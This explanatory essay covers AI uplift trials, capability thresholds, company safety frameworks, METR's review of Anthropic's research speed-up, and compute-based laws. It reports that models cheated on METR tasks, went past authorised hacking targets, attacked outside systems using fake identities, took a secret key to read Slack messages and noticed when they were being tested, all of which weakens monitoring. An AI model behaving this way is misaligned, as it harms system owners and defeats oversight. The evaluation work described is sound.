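In November 2026 METR tried a design in which nobody had to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human working time to speed up the same script, which gives a model extra training. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

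METR chose the task, so participants could not hold back awkward jobs. The pilot measures the advantage of one model over another, much as drug companies often compare a new medicine with a good existing treatment because it would be wrong to leave patients untreated. This design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot also covers only one task, and METR presents the note as unpolished work.

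Judgements of risk depend heavily on what a model is compared with. If three successive models each made people 1.8 times as fast as the one before, no single gain would look dramatic, but together they would make people almost six times as fast (1.8³). Anyone who sets a danger threshold in terms of uplift therefore has to choose a baseline. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call this an appropriate base case in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

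### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies worry that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Models already beat experts on some written biology tests, but these tests don't measure whether a model can help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

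Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. But success was so rare that the trial could also have missed a large effect. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the true success rates in the two groups. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

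Other results were more favourable to AI. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of them got through than people without it. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It gave an estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

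The trial also shows why it helps to fix the analysis in advance. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers excluded people who had missed too many sessions, the difference met that standard. Medical researchers usually treat the result for everyone they randomised as the main one, because people may drop out for reasons connected with the treatment.

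*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The study gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. It reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to over 17%. The study was only partly randomised, and ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

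Both studies used models from around mid-2025. Their participants and tasks differed, so the gap between the results doesn't have a single explanation, but we would expect such a gap if AI were much better at answering questions than at teaching practical skills. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What people do with the answers

Trials like these include human mistakes that benchmarks leave out, such as a beginner asking the wrong question or failing to notice a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

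People may also learn to trust AI too much. HeadTopics' *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は* describes a trial that randomly assigned 573 consultants to use either GPT-4 or web search on data science problems outside their expertise. Those with GPT-4 did better on all three kinds of problem but showed no sign of having learned the skills. They also became more likely to think that GPT-4 could solve problems it couldn't, which a company would have missed if it had measured only the quality of their work.

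### Stand-ins for harm

Nobody can run a trial whose endpoint is a successful attack, so researchers use harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. Medical researchers know from long experience how badly such stand-ins can mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are linked to sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave survivors drugs to suppress them. The drugs did so, but in a trial of two of them, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

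A trial that stands in for an attack could be easier or harder than a real one. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, which made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But it also stopped participants from getting help from other people and ended after eight weeks, which made success harder. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

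An average effect is also less useful for judging misuse than for choosing a medicine. A doctor wants to know how much a medicine helps a typical patient, but a few unusually able or determined people may account for most of the danger from misuse. Suppose 10,000 people attempted something terrible, and AI raised their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected number of successes would rise from 10 to 20, but by the formula above, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect that change.

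### Slow trials and frequent releases

Participants in the laboratory trial put in a total of roughly 22,600 hours. METR's first developer trial was much smaller, but its 246 two-hour jobs at $150 an hour still cost about $74,000 in pay. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* argues for cheaper designs, though even those might cost $10,000 or more for each new model.

A good drug trial remains useful for a long time because medicines stay the same for years, but AI models change while a trial is still running. Two new models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the researchers gave participants each one as it was released. *Lessons from an AI Sprint* (Wendering et al., 2025) describes a three-day experiment with 22 researchers and acknowledges that the models tested were already outdated. Even METR's pilot appeared after Anthropic had released two newer versions of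 Fable.

A trial can still be worth the money if it shows how well a cheaper test predicts real effects. If scores on a written biology test rose over several generations of models, but none of the models helped beginners in the laboratory, assessors would have good reason to give that test less weight. They would still need to repeat the trial occasionally, because a later model might be good enough to help them.

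### When the agent works alone

When an agent works by itself, there are no users to randomise, but researchers can sometimes randomise the work instead. A company could send a random half of its invoices to an agent and the rest to its clerks, then compare the errors. This would be a good test of whether the agent handles routine invoices better than a clerk does, but it would probably miss rarer behaviour, such as breaking into another company's computers. The agent could also harm the clerks' half of the work. If it emptied the company's bank account, for example, the clerks couldn't make payments either.

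Companies therefore also have to measure what agents do alone. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models. An uplift trial would measure the agent's ability together with the skill of the person using it.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI, apparently because the novices did not get the models to perform at their best. A model could therefore show little uplift in a trial and still be dangerous as an agent, because it would not depend on a novice to ask the right questions.

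## How capability findings become decisions about risk

A company that has measured what its model can do still has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards. The largest AI companies have written policies for this decision. Assessors start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm, and look for the steps where most people would get stuck. They then test whether the model helps with those steps. If the results exceed a capability threshold, a level the company set in advance, the company has to strengthen its safeguards before going ahead.

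### Four biology tests and one rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this method to biological weapons. One of its threat models is a novice trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI thinks such a person would mainly lack laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, so it gave Astra four tests of those skills. It compared each result with a reference score based on how well experts do.

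| Test | Mark to beat | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit on how well Astra could answer. On that basis, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI rated it "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative, which weakens the support for the rating. It calls the rating precautionary and says laboratory trials might change it. The trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main endpoint makes that plausible.

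The next level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a new kind of threat, or that could complete the whole process without people. Astra scored below the provisional thresholds on all four current tests for this level.

An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The company that wants to sell the model also writes the threat models, sets the thresholds and runs most of the tests.

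### A chain with invented numbers

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a year, and the company wants to estimate how often an agent will break into somebody else's computer system without permission. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Chance | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives its agents tasks (scale of use) | | 1,000,000 |
| The agent meets an obstacle that a break-in would get round | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
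| It has an open internet connection (access) | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| It tries to break in (propensity) | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| It is skilled enough to succeed (capability) | 1 in 5 | 1 |
| Nobody stops it in time (defences) | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

With the current model, the company should expect about one break-in every ten years. A new model that succeeds four times in five would raise that to four. But if the new model were also only a tenth as likely to attempt a break-in, the figure would fall to 0.4, making the more capable model the safer choice. Giving either model ten times as many tasks would multiply the risk by ten.

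Capability can affect more than one row. If the new model tries as often as the old one but also gets past the company's monitoring three times in ten, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.1 a year to 1.2. It might also get onto the internet on its own, as the models that breached Hugging Face did. In either case, assessors who change only the capability row will underestimate the risk.

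The reasoning is different for misuse. A criminal supplies the intention to break in, so the model's own tendency to break in matters less, and its tendency to refuse matters more.

### Three company frameworks

| Company and policy | Dangers it tracks | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
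| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by its own models, AI-accelerated research | AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI-accelerated research, loss of human control | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

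OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical, because a Critical model could do harm before release. Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not keep its models safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that version 3 replaced this commitment with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that commitments by one company no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

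None of these thresholds depends on AGI, but some are very broad. For example, a model would need many different skills to replace a whole research team. Google DeepMind also has levels for models that understand their situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. This is close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

Assessors also use general evidence when a specific test fails. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, but Sol cheated on many of the long tasks (METR, 2026). Excluding those attempts, METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR instead relied on Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

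A list of tracked dangers can also be incomplete. Anthropic warned investors that some capabilities might be discovered only after a released model had caused a serious incident, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level. To reach this level, a model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

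OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. According to OpenAI's launch page, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. But some of Astra's answers may have come from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this test and Sol 5.5%. Some press coverage compared Astra's 100% on the old test with Sol's 5.5% on the new one, which greatly exaggerated the improvement. On Artificial Analysis's general index, the two models scored almost the same in OpenAI's launch results, at 61.2 and 60.9.

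OpenAI's security specialists then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a fully protected target.

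OpenAI's caution makes sense, even though one browser and one operating system are fairly weak evidence for "many" systems and another assessor might reasonably have waited for more. If the rating was too high, OpenAI lost some time and made the model less convenient to use, but a rating that was too low could have given criminals a very good hacking tool.

### What the rating changed

OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under new security rules. It also encrypted copies of Astra, monitored all the model's work with tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

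OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards for the public release against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions without authorisation. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. On prompts designed to talk models out of refusing, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. A persistent attacker could probably get past refusals alone, so OpenAI added software that checks conversations for signs of an attack. To catch unauthorised actions, OpenAI monitors the agent's reasoning and behaviour and can pause a task. It expected this to interrupt some legitimate work.

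OpenAI also restricted access. Security professionals often need to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. The ordinary version of Astra completes 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders.

### A better hacker that broke fewer rules

The hacking scores don't measure whether Astra will attack systems it shouldn't. To test this, OpenAI took some of the hardest puzzles from ExploitGym, another hacking test, and planted a copy of each answer in a nearby system that Astra had no permission to attack. Reaching the planted answer took much less skill than solving the puzzle.

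OpenAI's launch page reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of these tests. The system card gives 55% for Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never went beyond its target, even though it solved the assigned puzzle only 1.3% of the time and so had plenty of reason to cheat. Astra, the more capable model, was less likely to misuse its skill, at least in this situation. But the test contained only two planted systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that a score of zero doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere.

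The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it simulated difficult hacking tests in which someone appeared to have left the internet connected by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it created fake identities to persuade software developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the situation was simulated, so it might behave better with real targets. But OpenAI reports that models from more than one company attacked outside systems during security tests in 2026, so the simulated scenario is plausible.

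These results suggest that Astra follows explicit limits well but sometimes treats the lack of a limit as permission. That is a problem for ordinary users, who can't list everything an agent shouldn't do.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, using a simulator to produce the tools' responses. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them and by Sol in 73. In one case, Astra was supposed to find out why a program was sending duplicate notifications, but it took the program's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

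Astra's behaviour was also harder to check. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, which is less useful if the model can control what it writes there. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

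In the chain above, Astra has higher capability than Sol and apparently a lower propensity to break in, but monitoring may catch it less often. Nobody has good enough numbers for these factors to know which model poses more risk overall.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. Faster progress would leave less time to check each model before using it to help build the next.

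In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey had too few participants and asked questions that were too coarse. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", which would put the speedup below the threshold.

Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that using AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but it was very unsure of this figure too.

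Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before.

METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scores that had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, would then rise by 19.

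A general index is reasonable evidence here because the threshold is about the overall pace of progress. But the calculation assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. It also depends on the earlier period, and METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. 80,000 Hours describes another explanation, from the philosopher Toby Ord. One of the new models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which may have given a one-off boost. Allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4.

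METR also had evidence that did not depend on the index. It conducted about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these reports little weight because they came from informal polls. One researcher's productivity is also a poor measure of the whole company's, because others may be waiting for computing power or for an experiment to finish.

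Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

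The index did not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's calculation from the company's private scores came to 1.97, and its interval ran from well below 2 to well above it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

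Acting on expectations makes sense when safeguards take months to build. If Anthropic had waited until the whole interval was above 2, the speed-up might have gone well past the threshold before the company responded. But outsiders can check a test result more easily than an expectation. A threshold like this is also useful only if crossing it leads to the promised precautions, and at the time of the filing Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

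### Laws that start with generality

The European Union's AI Act considers both general ability and specific dangers. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It treats such a model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

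The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four risks for every such developer to examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the code, developers should also consider a model's propensities and the tools it can use, along with its capabilities.

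A model above the compute limit is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also classify a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar structure. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers of these models must publish how they assess catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in particular ways, such as through help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its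 developer's control.

The US government has also influenced releases without a legal requirement. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Forkast describes the review framework as voluntary.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers like compute limits because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

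C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but California's law would not cover it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. If Kaplan counted operations as California's law does, those models were below the law's limit, and Anthropic would not have had to publish the report the law requires for each new frontier model. The company's other duties under the law could still apply if it had trained any model above the limit. Kaplan added that public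 estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high, so outsiders would have struggled to tell which models the law covered.

The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, and the last figure is below both legal limits. Training compute also excludes the computing power and tools that people give a model after release.

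METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed it. Compute is still reasonable for choosing which new models to examine first, since Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But low compute is poor evidence that a model is safe, so regulators also need a way to extend the rules to smaller models that score high on tests of dangerous capabilities. The European Commission already has that power, and California's law requires the state to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.
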